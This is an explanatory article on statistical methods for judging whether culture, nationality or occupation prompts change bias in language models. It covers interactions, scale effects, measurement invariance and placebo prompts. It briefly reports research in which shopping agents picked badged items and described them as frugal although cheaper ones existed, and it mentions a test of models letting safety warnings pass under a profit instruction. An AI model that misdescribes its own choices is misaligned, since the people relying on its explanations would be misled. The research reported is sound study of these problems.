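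The manual lists H0F first, and the PyPI page for a Python version of the package confirms that H0F is the default. Ontrup and colleagues cite the paper that developed the H0p test but do not say which option they chose. If they left the setting unchanged, they tested H0F. The choice probably does not affect their conclusions. Konietschke and colleagues point out that even the H0F tests can only detect differences that appear in the relative effects, and the interaction statistics in the culture experiment were far too large for the option to matter much. It could matter for a borderline result, so a study should report which option it used.

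### Comparing models within each context

Follow-up comparisons can show which cells are responsible for a significant interaction. Konietschke and colleagues give a simple one-factor example using brain recordings from 160 patients with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, or memory complaints without a significant deficit. The overall test showed a difference among the three groups (p = 0.0002). Pairwise comparisons then showed that patients with only memory complaints differed from both other groups, while those with Alzheimer's disease and mild impairment did not differ detectably from each other (p = 0.91).

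In the culture experiment, the equivalent would be to compare every pair of models within every culture. Five models make 10 pairs, so four cultures would require 40 comparisons for each measure. Even if the models did not differ, about two of the 40 would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The researchers would have to correct for this, and rankFD can do so for comparisons that the user specifies.

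Such comparisons could test whether LLaMA and Mistral really switched order on the compatibility of responsibility and profit. LLaMA scored significantly higher than Mistral when the models were given no role. To establish a crossover, the researchers would also need to show that Mistral scored significantly higher than LLaMA under the adhocracy prompt.

A company that knows its own culture may care more about these comparisons than about the interaction. In the invented example, a clan company wants to know that A scores one point higher than B in its setting. The interaction contrast of 3 matters more to someone advising companies of both kinds.

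### Yes-or-no answers and repeated material

The ANOVA-type test treats every answer as independent. This is reasonable when a researcher runs one question many times and draws conclusions only about that exact wording. It is less reasonable when the same documents appear in every condition, as in So's experiment on whether a profit instruction makes models let safety warnings pass. Some warnings are more alarming than others, so answers about the same document tend to be alike.

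A logistic mixed model can allow for this when the outcome is yes or no. It predicts the log odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

log odds = baseline + model + context + (model × context) + document.

The researcher chose the models and contexts deliberately, so the analysis estimates a separate effect for each (a fixed effect). It treats the documents as a sample from a larger population (a random effect). The model × context interaction measures how much more the context changes the log odds in one language model than in another. If a profit instruction affects some documents more than others, the analysis should let the context effect vary by document. Otherwise it will usually overstate how certain the result is.

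Ordinal mixed models extend this approach to rating scales. They predict the odds of an answer at or below each step of the scale, with a separate cut-off for each step, so the steps need not be equally large. The common version assumes that a prompt shifts all the cut-offs by the same amount, so it is a poor choice when a prompt mainly spreads the answers out, as in the example of ones and nines. An ordinal mixed model suits an experiment with many questions or several wordings of each prompt, while the rank test is simpler for a single question asked many times.

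### Paired choices

Some experiments ask a model to choose between two options instead of giving a rating. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as which of two countries "has better vibes". The models chose while working on a task such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The 15 countries formed 105 pairs, and the researchers repeated each comparison 20 times in each context, with the countries in both orders.

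They used the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test to compare two contexts. Each pair of countries has its own table showing how often each country won in each context. The test combines the evidence from all 105 tables without merging them, so a strong preference within one pair does not distort the comparison.

As a smaller example, suppose a model chooses between two options 20 times in a news article and 20 times in a Reddit post. It picks the first option 14 times in the news article and 8 times in the Reddit post. If context made no difference, we would expect 11 in each, so the news count is 3 too high. For a second pair of options, again with 20 choices in each context, the counts are 10 and 6, so the news count is 2 too high. The total excess is 5, and its variance under chance alone is also 5 (2.54 from the first pair and 2.46 from the second). The test statistic is the squared excess divided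 by the variance, 25/5 = 5, which gives a p-value of about 0.025. Neither pair would be significant alone (p = 0.06 and 0.20).

Excesses in opposite directions cancel out, so the test detects a consistent shift well but often misses a mixture of shifts. The result also depends on which option counts as first in each pair. A researcher who suspects that a context favors richer countries should therefore put the richer country first in every pair.

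The test shows whether context affects one model's choices. A researcher can find out whether context affects two models differently by putting both models' choices into a logistic regression with a model × context interaction term.

### Leanings need two factors and group gaps need three

The analysis also depends on the kind of bias being studied. If context changes a leaning more in one model than in another, that is a two-way interaction between context and model, as in the culture experiment. A group gap is already a difference between two sets of answers, so if context changes the gap more in one model than in another, that is a three-way interaction between group, context and model.

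This invented table gives the scores that two models award to identical job applications with a man's or a woman's name.

| | Clan, man's name | Clan, woman's name | Market, man's name | Market, woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

Model A has a gap of 0 points under the clan prompt and 1 point under the market prompt. Model B has a gap of 0.5 points under both. The average gap is therefore 0.5 points for each model. The three-way contrast, (1 - 0) - (0.5 - 0.5) = 1, measures how much more the gap changes between prompts for Model A than for Model B.

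The two-way interaction between model and context cannot replace this test. Model A's average score falls from 7 to 4.5 under the market prompt while model B's stays the same, but most of that fall affects men and women alike. If A had given both applicants a 5 under the market prompt, the two-way interaction would still be large even though A would have no gender gap.

Three-way interactions are harder to detect because they combine more noisy averages. A simple gap compares two cells, while a three-way contrast involves eight. If every cell has the same number of answers and the same spread, the three-way contrast has four times the variance and twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error). Estimating it as precisely as a simple gap therefore takes four times as many answers in each cell. An experiment large enough to find a gender gap may be much too small to show that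 the gap depends on both the model and the company culture.

Researchers can simplify the analysis by calculating the gap first and treating it as the outcome. For each model and context, Trhlik and colleagues subtracted the average rank of Global North countries from that of Global South countries. Testing whether context affects this gap differently across models again requires only a two-way interaction. The extra noise remains because the gap includes the errors of both averages.

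### Why significance in one model and not in another is not enough

If a prompt has a significant effect in one model but not in another, it doesn't follow that the models differ. Researchers sometimes draw this conclusion after testing the prompt separately in each model. Suppose a market prompt lowers model A's rating by 1.0 point and model B's by 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.4. The effect is significant in A (p = 0.01) but not in B (p = 0.13). However, the difference between the effects is only 0.4, with a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. The p-value for the difference is 0.48, so there is no good evidence that the prompt affected the models differently.

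Comparing only significance labels can also hide a difference between models. In the first example, the market prompt lowered A's rating by 4 points and B's by 1. With enough runs, both effects would be significant, so the labels would match even though the prompt affected A four times as much.

Counting significant results has the same weakness. Trhlik and colleagues ran 60 tests on each model, one for each combination of trait and context pair. Context had a significant effect in 15 tests for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for Mistral Small 4, 21 for Qwen3, 22 for Llama 3.3 70B and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If context had no effect, about three of the 60 would be significant by chance, so all five models appear to be sensitive to context.

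The researchers also describe Claude as the most sensitive model and Llama 3.1 8B as the least. The counts suggest this but are not a direct test of it. They depend on each model's consistency as well as how far its choices shift. The analysis kept only the roughly 80 percent of decisions that came out the same when the two countries swapped places, so a more consistent model would have more usable data and could pass more tests with the same shift. Claude's lead is large enough that a direct test might well confirm it. The middle three models are only one or two tests apart, so their order means very little.

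## When does a significant interaction fail to show a difference in bias?

A culture prompt can shift two models' leanings by the same amount and still produce a significant interaction in their answers. The interaction may come from the rating scale, from the wording of one prompt, or from statements that do not measure the same thing in both models, and a small p-value does not rule out any of these explanations.

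### The size of a shift depends on the scale

Suppose two models repeatedly choose between a cheap supplier and a greener one. Under a market prompt, model A picks the greener supplier in 50 percent of runs and model B in 90 percent. A clan prompt raises both models' log odds of picking it by 1, which takes A to 73 percent and B to 96 percent. A has moved by 23 percentage points and B by only 6, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in log odds.

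*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) described the general problem using memory experiments. Psychologists measure how often people recall something, but they want to know how much information the memory still holds. Usually they can assume that more information means more correct answers, but they don't know how many more. Loftus took one set of invented results, in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another, and drew four possible curves linking information to correct answers. Two curves preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

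An interaction is removable if renumbering the scale, while keeping its order, could make it disappear. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use the example of a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They found that experimental psychologists were mostly unaware of removable interactions, 33 years after Loftus's article.

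The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose model A rates a statement 8 under a clan prompt and 4 under a market prompt, while model B rates it 9 and 8. A falls by 4 points and B by 1. If we renumber the labels so that 4 stays 4, 8 becomes 5 and 9 becomes 6, both models fall by 1 point, although no answer has changed. If B had instead scored 7 and 6, no renumbering that kept the labels in order could remove the interaction, because A would still be above B under the clan prompt and below it under the market prompt.

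In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) give a rule for tables with two rows and two columns: the smallest of the three effects (the two main effects and the interaction) is always open to this doubt. Halving the interaction contrast puts it on the same scale as the main effects. In the example with B at 9 and 8, both main effects are 2.5 and the interaction is 1.5, so the interaction is the doubtful effect. With B at 7 and 6, the doubtful effect is B's half-point lead in the overall average.

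The objection is weaker when the measured outcome is what people care about. If an assistant chooses suppliers, 23 extra green choices in every 100 matter more than 6, regardless of the change in log odds. The scale matters most when a researcher infers an underlying leaning from ratings, as in the culture experiment. Researchers who do this should report the interaction on at least two scales, and say so if it appears on only one.

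### Ranks do not help when answers crowd at the end

Ontrup and colleagues used ranks, which stay the same when someone renumbers the labels, but ranks are also a scale with its own way of measuring distance. In the example with A at 8 and 4 and B at 9 and 8, the relative effects fall from 0.5 to 0.125 for A and from 0.875 to 0.5 for B. Both fall by 0.375, so the rank analysis shows no interaction, although the averages showed a contrast of 3 points.

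Ranks also cannot recover differences that the questionnaire did not record. For example, support for green suppliers might have no upper limit, while a seven-point questionnaire records everything from 7 upwards as 7. If a market prompt lowers model A's support from 7 to 5 and model B's from 9 to 7, both fall by 2, but the questionnaire records A falling from 7 to 5 and B staying at 7. In ranks, A falls from 0.625 to 0.125 and B stays at 0.625. Renumbering the answers cannot undo this, because all the answers at the top have the same label.

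In that example, the two models tie under the clan prompt and differ under the market prompt. Under Loftus's rule, this interaction would count as safe because renumbering the rating scale can't separate two equal ratings. Garcia-Marques and colleagues advise caution because the tie may only mean that both models have reached the top of the scale.

Claude's near-perfect supply chain ratings suggest that a ceiling effect may well have contributed to the interaction. The models rated working with suppliers higher under the clan prompt than under the market prompt, so they may have had little room to differ under clan and plenty under market. The interaction for suppliers had the largest test statistic of the five, but we can't tell from that how much of it came from the ceiling.

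Researchers can check for crowding at the ends of the scale by reporting what share of answers in each cell used the highest or lowest label. An ordinal mixed model can handle moderate crowding, but if every answer is at the top, it cannot estimate how far above the top label a language model stands. Asking harder questions is a better solution. A question about accepting a 5 percent higher price for lower emissions would probably leave more room for answers to move in either direction.

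### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes between giving a questionnaire to 100 people, which shows how opinion varies in a population, and running one model 100 times on the same prompt, which shows how that model's answers vary. Repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's output, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are.

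DeepSeek gave the same answer all 100 times to a statement about whether responsibility and profit are compatible (a standard deviation of 0.00), so it would probably give a different answer to that exact prompt less than about 3 percent of the time. Another 900 runs would lower that limit, but they would not show how DeepSeek would answer a rephrased version of the statement.

Low variation also makes it easier for small differences to reach statistical significance. Without a role, Mistral and LLaMA averaged 6.01 and 5.85 on working with suppliers, a difference of 0.16 on a seven-point scale. With 100 runs each, an ordinary t-test on those averages gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With the same averages and spread, the p-value would be about 0.25 with 10 runs each, and it would fall below any chosen threshold with enough runs.

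Standardized effect sizes do not solve this. Cohen's d divides a difference by the standard deviation, and psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. Claude scored only 0.25 points higher than GPT-4o on the supplier statements, but both models answered so consistently that d is about 1.6. That would be a very large difference among people, but here both models strongly favor cooperation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to judge effect sizes against the variation typical of language models, not of people.

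Counting related observations as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. In a deliberate demonstration, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) treated 90 pairs of results as independent, which overstated the effective sample size about tenfold and made nonsignificant differences significant. The error can be much larger with language models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all answers to related prompts into one cluster, and reports that counting rows separately in one of its measurements would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

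The usual remedy is to reduce each independent unit to one number before running any test, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends to students. For a claim about clan prompts in general, the unit is a separately written clan prompt, and the culture experiment had only one.

The experiment ran each prompt more than once, which guarded against mistaking random variation for an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes this risk in studies with a single answer per prompt. But repeating the same prompts could not show how much the answers depended on the prompts' wording.

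### One text per culture

Each culture in the experiment had only one description, so the effect of clan culture can't be separated from the effect of that description's wording. If the phrase "work pressure" strongly affected LLaMA's answers but not Mistral's, the result would look like an interaction between model and culture.

Models react differently to particular words. In *Machine individuality* (2026), ten open models rated a large set of words on 14 characteristics, such as the age at which people learn them. The analysis separated each model's reactions to particular words from the ratings that all models shared, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, and random noise. These reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average. They are interactions between model and text, and they arose without any company culture in the prompt.

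Superficial changes to a questionnaire can also affect the scores. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used models to simulate survey respondents and found that changing the questionnaire's language moved the average rating of a statement by 0.26 points, about five times the variation between identical runs. Splitting the questionnaire into separate requests also changed the scores. An error bar based only on repeated runs leaves out this variation.

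When a study tests only one clan text, the usual standard error leaves out variation between texts, which could be large. As an invented example, suppose a model's average rating varies between clan texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and its answers to the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 100 runs of one text, the usual standard error is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. But the average has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.03²), or about 0.50, as an estimate of the model's response to clan texts in general. Running each of ten texts ten times, still 100 runs in total, would reduce this to √(0.5²/10 + 0.3²/100), or about 0.16.

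A researcher could therefore ask several people to describe each culture, then give every description to every model. The interaction is convincing if models differ more in their response to a change of culture than to a change of wording within one culture. If LLaMA and Mistral differ as much in their response to a switch between two clan descriptions as to a switch from clan to adhocracy, there is no reason to attribute the interaction to culture. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt as a placebo would show how much any extra text changes the answers.

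Testing more wordings would not remove a confound that all of them share. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that ambiguous prompts can change things the experimenter meant to hold constant. A model might answer as if for a small family business under a clan prompt and a large listed corporation under a market prompt. That could easily affect its answer on whether anything matters besides keeping stockholders happy, since a family business may have no outside stockholders. Stating the same size, industry and ownership in every prompt would reduce this problem.

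### Do the statements measure the same thing in every model?

A questionnaire combines several statements because any one of them measures an attitude imperfectly. Cronbach's alpha indicates how well the statements hang together. For k statements,

α = k/(k - 1) × (1 - sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is about 0 when the answers are unrelated and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together, because the total then varies far more than it would if they were unrelated. It can be negative if answers to statements that should agree tend to move in opposite directions. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.70.

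The table shows the values that Ontrup and colleagues report. Its last row gives the values they cite from studies of people.

| Answers | Responsibility and profit | Long-term gains | Short-term gains | Suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | .77 | .66 | .25 | .82 | .82 |
| Clan | .68 | .53 | none | .35 | .21 |
| Adhocracy | .46 | .19 | none | .86 | .72 |
| Market | .23 | -.08 (sign uncertain) | .35 | .49 | .83 |
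| Hierarchy | .03 | -.56 (sign uncertain) | .003 | .82 | .26 |
| People | .71 | .57 | .64 | .70 | .64 |

The two uncertain values appear in a text version of the paper as "08" and "56", without the decimal point that every other value has. Most likely, the conversion to text dropped a minus sign along with the decimal point. The sign matters little under market, where alpha is close to zero either way, but it matters a lot under hierarchy, where .56 would almost match the human value and -.56 would mean that the statements contradicted one another. Recalculating alpha from the published data would show which sign is correct.

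The ethics questionnaire (PRESOR) worked badly with either sign. The researchers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the correlations between statements fit the groups the questionnaire's designers intended. The comparative fit index was .81 and the error measure RMSEA was .11, while researchers usually want at least .90 or .95 for the first and less than .08 for the second. Some statements had almost no connection with their group, and the analysis could not estimate the short-term group at all, probably because its statements correlated negatively.

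This is why the researchers analyzed only one statement from each group, although with a single statement they could not check whether it measured the intended attitude. They say they chose the statements with the highest factor loadings, those most closely tied to their group. They had no loadings to compare for the short-term group, so it is unclear how they chose the stockholder statement.

The supply chain questionnaire (GSCP) did better, with a fit index of .98 and an RMSEA of .07. Its overall alphas of .82 were higher than the human values, but reliability varied across cultures. Ontrup and colleagues advise caution about both clan scores and the hierarchy score for customers. The market score for suppliers, with a reliability of .49, deserves the same caution, especially since Ontrup and colleagues base one of their main conclusions on comparing clan with market.

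#### Low alpha can simply mean that everyone agreed

Alpha can be low even when the statements are good, because it also depends on how much the runs and models differ. Suppose four statements share a variance S, because some runs or models give greener answers than others, and each statement also has its own unrelated variance E. Alpha is then 4S/(4S + E). If S and E are both 1, alpha is 0.80. If a clan prompt makes all the models' answers similarly green and S falls to 0.1, alpha drops to 0.29, although the statements are no noisier.

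This may be what happened to the supply chain scores under clan culture, where ratings were high. The clan average could still be a good estimate, but it would be hard to tell models apart within that culture. Low variation cannot explain a truly negative alpha, which requires answers to move in opposite directions.

High alpha values also need careful interpretation. The overall alpha pools answers from five models, so it partly reflects whether the same models score high on every statement. That pattern rests on five models, however many times each one answered. Garzón and colleagues found that simulated people built only from demographic details gave consistent but undifferentiated answers, which did not reproduce an interaction known from research on retirement saving. Simulations built from fuller survey histories did reproduce it.

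#### Measurement invariance

Comparing two models also requires that the same underlying view leads to the same answers in both. This property is measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing human tests with tests designed for AI, gives the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X is the answer, ξ is the attitude, and g is the group of respondents, here a model. For a given attitude, the distribution of answers should be the same for every model.

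A simple way to see what can go wrong is to write a rating as

rating = starting point + sensitivity × attitude + noise.

If model A agrees more readily than model B with any statement, its ratings start higher. This distorts a comparison of the two models' averages, but it cancels out of the interaction as long as A agrees equally readily under every culture. A difference in sensitivity, meaning how many points a rating moves per unit of attitude, does not cancel out. If a market prompt lowers both models' attitude by 1 unit, a model with a sensitivity of 2 falls by 2 points and a model with a sensitivity of 1 falls by 1 point. The interaction then shows only that one model uses a wider range of the rating scale.

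There is strong evidence that differences between models often come from how they use a rating scale. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gave 56 models a personality test containing both ordinary and reversed statements. A talkative person should agree with "I am talkative" and disagree with "I am quiet", so scores on the two kinds of statement should correlate negatively across respondents. Across models, the correlations were positive, ranging from .61 to .81 depending on the trait. This implies that 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models came from a general tendency to answer high or low, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people.

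That finding strengthens the suspicion of acquiescence in LLaMA's and DeepSeek's answers without a role, but it does not show that acquiescence also caused the culture interactions. Acquiescence would explain them if a culture prompt made one model more inclined to agree with statements and left another unchanged. Ontrup and colleagues report no test of invariance between models that could exclude this. An equal number of reversed statements under every culture would help. Even good reliability would not be enough, because a test can be reliable without measuring what its designers intended, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out.

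### A wider gap or a reversed order

If none of these problems applies and the interaction is real, its effect on the choice of model depends on whether the models' order changes. If A's agreement is 8 in a clan culture and 4 in a market culture, and B's is 9 and 8, B agrees more in both. A company that wants the model more favorable to responsible business should choose B whatever its culture, unless cost or other qualities matter more. Culture affects only how much agreement the company would give up by choosing A. A loss of 1 point might be acceptable in a clan company, while a loss of 4 points in a market company might not be.

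If B scored 7 and 6 instead, the clan company should choose A and the market company should choose B, but an overall ranking would recommend B to both. A crossover therefore matters more in practice, and renumbering the scale doesn't remove it. It is just as vulnerable to the other problems, since one oddly worded prompt can reverse an order as easily as it can widen a gap.

The best candidate for a meaningful difference in bias in the culture experiment is the apparent reversal in the order of LLaMA and Mistral under the adhocracy prompt. It would matter to an innovative company choosing between the two models, but the evidence for it comes from one statement, one adhocracy text and averages that the researchers did not compare directly.

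The choice of the less biased model can also reverse without any crossover in the ratings, because bias may be measured as distance from a standard. Suppose a company takes its own staff's average rating of 7 as the standard. A gives 8 under clan and 4 under market, while B gives 9 and 8. B's rating is higher in both cultures, but A is closer to the standard under clan (1 point away against 2) and B is closer under market (1 point against 3).

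## Do answers given in a role show bias or obedience to the prompt?

Each culture prompt ends by telling the model which values its responses should reflect. A model that gives a more competitive answer under the market prompt has therefore followed its instructions, and it seems odd to call that a bias. This objection is strongest against the main effect of culture, because any model that follows instructions would produce one. That effect had the largest test statistic on every measure in the culture experiment, but it is the paper's weakest evidence of bias.

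The role sentence adds a further difficulty because "You are an employee" invites the model to predict what such a person would say. If real employees of a competitive firm would rate the compatibility of responsibility and profit at 4 out of 9, a model that answers 4 has predicted them well, and one that answers 8 has ignored the role or misjudged the employees. We can't infer from either rating what the model would recommend if the firm's managers asked for advice.

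### The same instruction, different answers

The main reply to this objection is that none of the prompts mentions suppliers or the environment. A model told to value achievement and goal orientation still has to fill in for itself whether a company with those values would care about greener suppliers. Every model received the same words, so any differences between their answers come from the models.

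However, models could also differ only in how strongly they follow a role. A culture prompt might shift every model's answers in the same direction but shift LLaMA's twice as far as Mistral's, and this alone would produce an interaction. One way to check is to compare how the models rank the four cultures. If one model rates green suppliers higher under adhocracy than under hierarchy and another does the reverse, a difference in strength cannot explain it. The best-known contrast in the experiment does not rule out a difference in strength. Both LLaMA and Mistral linked responsibility with profit under clan culture, and only Mistral did so under adhocracy, but LLaMA may just have reacted more strongly to a prompt that lowered both models' ratings.

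Research on real firms provides a rough check on the assumptions in the models' answers, and LLaMA's low ratings under the adhocracy prompt did not match that research. Ontrup and colleagues also cite Osei, who found no relation between market culture and environmental performance, so an answer that treats a competitive company as hostile to green supply chains goes beyond what this research supports. The studies they cite on hierarchy disagree with one another.

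This comparison is loose, because employees of a competitive firm might care little about emissions even if regulation forces the firm to emit less. To find out whether a model misjudges such employees, researchers would have to ask them how much they care about emissions.

### Would any added text have changed the answers?

Both the objection and the reply depend on models responding to what the culture prompts mean, but some of the change might come from adding any text at all. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* by adding one detail about a person to each question. Some details were related to culture, such as a country, a name or a favorite food. Others served as placebos and should have been irrelevant, such as a house number, a favorite planet or a favorite programming language.

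The researchers tested nine kinds of detail, with 30 examples of each, and wrote five versions of each prompt. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets, which made 270,000 answers per model. Two datasets, on etiquette and on culturally dependent inferences, should have been much more sensitive to culture than the other two, on science and on commonsense ethics.

Answers from three of the four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo) varied about as much with the irrelevant details as with the cultural ones. Adding a country or a food changed up to 15 of Llama's 50 answers to science questions, where neither should matter. Mentioning India changed 7 answers and mentioning biryani changed 14, although both details point to the same culture. Only GPT-4 behaved roughly as expected. All four models are now old, and the strongest did best, so newer models may have less of this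 problem. But Mistral 7B is also the model named in the culture experiment, which didn't test irrelevant details for comparison.

Irrelevant text can also push answers in a consistent direction. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) placed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each of 62 political statements and asked the model for an opinion. The articles described everyday objects, music genres or U.S. presidents. The researchers combined ten question wordings with four ways of pressing for a clear opinion, which gave 40 test scores for each article, and compared the scores using a mixed model.

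Some of the irrelevant paragraphs consistently shifted the scores in one direction. After a paragraph about sinks, the model sometimes compared sinks to economic systems, and in one answer it spoke as a sink. The main analysis used a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to refuse less often, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary models. Still, a single irrelevant paragraph used as a placebo could by chance shift ratings in the same direction as a market prompt, so a culture experiment should include several placebos.

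### What nationality and occupation prompts add

Nationality prompts test models' assumptions better than organizational culture prompts do, because surveys show how people in each country actually answer. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with survey results for 107 countries and territories, and they later extended the work to GPT-4o. They had five OpenAI models answer ten questions from international values surveys, first as an "average human being" and then as someone born and living in a particular country. They placed the answers on a map with axes from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, then measured the distance to the country's actual position.

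Telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person from a named country reduced the average distance between its answers and the real ones from 2.42 to 1.57. With this prompt, the three newest models moved closer to the real answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries. GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, where its answers had almost matched the average Finn's without the prompt.

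The Finnish result shows that obedience and bias can both contribute to the same change in answers. GPT-4o followed the instruction in that it changed its answers, but the change reflected a mistaken picture of Finland. Similarly, a market prompt could cause the model to change its answers, with its associations with competitive companies determining how they change.

Luther and Brown (2025) found similar problems in newer models. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, they gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a survey of work and cultural values. They ran it on each model 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named, then added up the model's distance from each country's published scores on six dimensions. Naming the country brought seven models closer to those scores overall, but moved Llama 3.1 further away for five of the six countries.

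Telling the models to answer as if from France had the strangest result. It increased their total distance from France from 1,310 to 1,489 and reduced their distance from the United States from 1,028 to 909. Telling them to answer as if from the United States reduced that distance to 892, so the French prompt moved the models almost as close to the United States as the American prompt did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from country to country, but neither was among the three most accurate models. A large change in a model's answers is therefore no evidence that it portrays the role well.

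Occupation prompts come closer to the workplace. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) reused the map and the ten questions in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, but replaced countries with 234 occupations. A typical prompt asked five open models to answer as "an average human being working as an accountant". It listed no values for the answers to reflect, so the models could not have been following an instruction about values. The answers still shifted in recognizable ways:

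- Designers, counselors and social workers were close to Protestant Europe, with strong self-expression values.
- Auditors, insurance underwriters and cybersecurity analysts had more secular and less self-expressive values, closer to the Confucian countries.
- Police officers and judges were nearer the middle of the map.
- Pastors had much more traditional values.

The models' results also differed for particular jobs. For Gemma 3 and the two GPT-OSS models, the occupations closest to Orthodox Europe were mostly in policing, prisons, law and insurance, but for Llama 3.3 they included pipefitters and building contractors. These differences support the reply to the compliance objection, because they arose from a job title alone. The researchers had no survey of real pipefitters or auditors, so the differences do not show which model was right.

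For most occupations, the answers stayed within a broadly Western part of the map. A role can therefore move a model's answers without removing its general leaning. An experiment that only compares roles would miss such a leaning, because all the roles share it. So for the culture prompts, a shift from clan to market and a shared pro-sustainability leaning could both be real.

### Do stated values carry over to behavior?

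A role may change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its decisions, such as which supplier it recommends, and companies care more about the decisions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that researchers could reliably detect an assigned personality in a model's questionnaire answers, but mostly not in its behavior on other tasks. If culture prompts work the same way, the experiment may have measured little more than how models describe themselves in a role.

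#### Assigned values in conversation

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether models express assigned values in conversation. They created 1,238 personas from real survey respondents, giving each a biography, a position on the same two value axes and a communication style. Pairs of personas discussed topics such as remote work and retirement age. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged which values each persona had expressed in its first two conversations. A strict measure required a clear lean towards the assigned values, while a lenient one also accepted a balanced position.

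| Model | Expressed assigned values (strict) | Expressed assigned values (lenient) | Changed values later (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

Even on the lenient measure, nearly half of GPT-4o's personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and the other two models did worse. Few personas changed later, so the main problem was getting the models to express the values at all. The exact percentages depend on an automated judge, and Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate.

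These failures weaken the compliance objection somewhat. Models that readily follow a role on a rating scale may not follow it when they also have another task. Models given personas with a persuasive communication style had three to five times the odds of failing to express the persona's values, perhaps because making a convincing argument competed with staying in character.

Removing the biographies raised strict faithfulness to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. This test used 82 personas spread evenly over the value combinations, so it included fewer personas with balanced values, which were harder to portray. The easier mix probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Gemma had the same personas and gained only 7 points. A company that adds pages of background to its system prompt might weaken the effect of a short statement of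 its values.

#### Assigned values in shopping and booking

Values had clearer effects on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of six kinds of website and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. Some prompts gave the user a broad value, such as frugality or tradition, and others gave a specific preference, such as vegan food. The researchers analyzed 427 completed runs.

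The assigned values often changed what the agents chose. Agents picked organic products for a user who valued universalism, which includes protecting nature, and looked for family-owned businesses for a traditional user. But prominent labels on the page often overrode the values. When buying headphones for a frugal user, agents consistently took the first pair with a discount badge and described the purchase as frugal, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less.

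Agents also took fewer steps on pages with promotional badges. When the prompt included a value, GPT-4o's average fell from 5.9 steps to 2.6. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so some of this difference may come from the tasks, but it remained when the researchers controlled for task type. In other runs, an agent planned to look for a long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

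A purchasing assistant might fail in a similar way. Under a clan prompt, it could explain that the company values lasting relationships with suppliers, then choose whichever supplier the website labels "best value". Evaluators would miss this problem if they used only a questionnaire or read the assistant's explanation without checking its choice.

#### When questionnaires do predict behavior

The gap between stated values and actions also appears without an assigned role. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and a group of people a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to choose between actions in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The average correlation between stated values and those expressed in choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Since people's stated values are also a weak guide to their choices, it would be unfair to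 treat the gap as a defect unique to language models.

Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of steering a model towards a value. Four models picked the action that best matched a named value with an average accuracy of 88.7 percent. Their accuracy fell when the prompt instead asked them to answer as a person who held that value, and Gemini had the largest average drop, at 3.9 percent. Taking on a role therefore made the models slightly worse at applying values they could identify.

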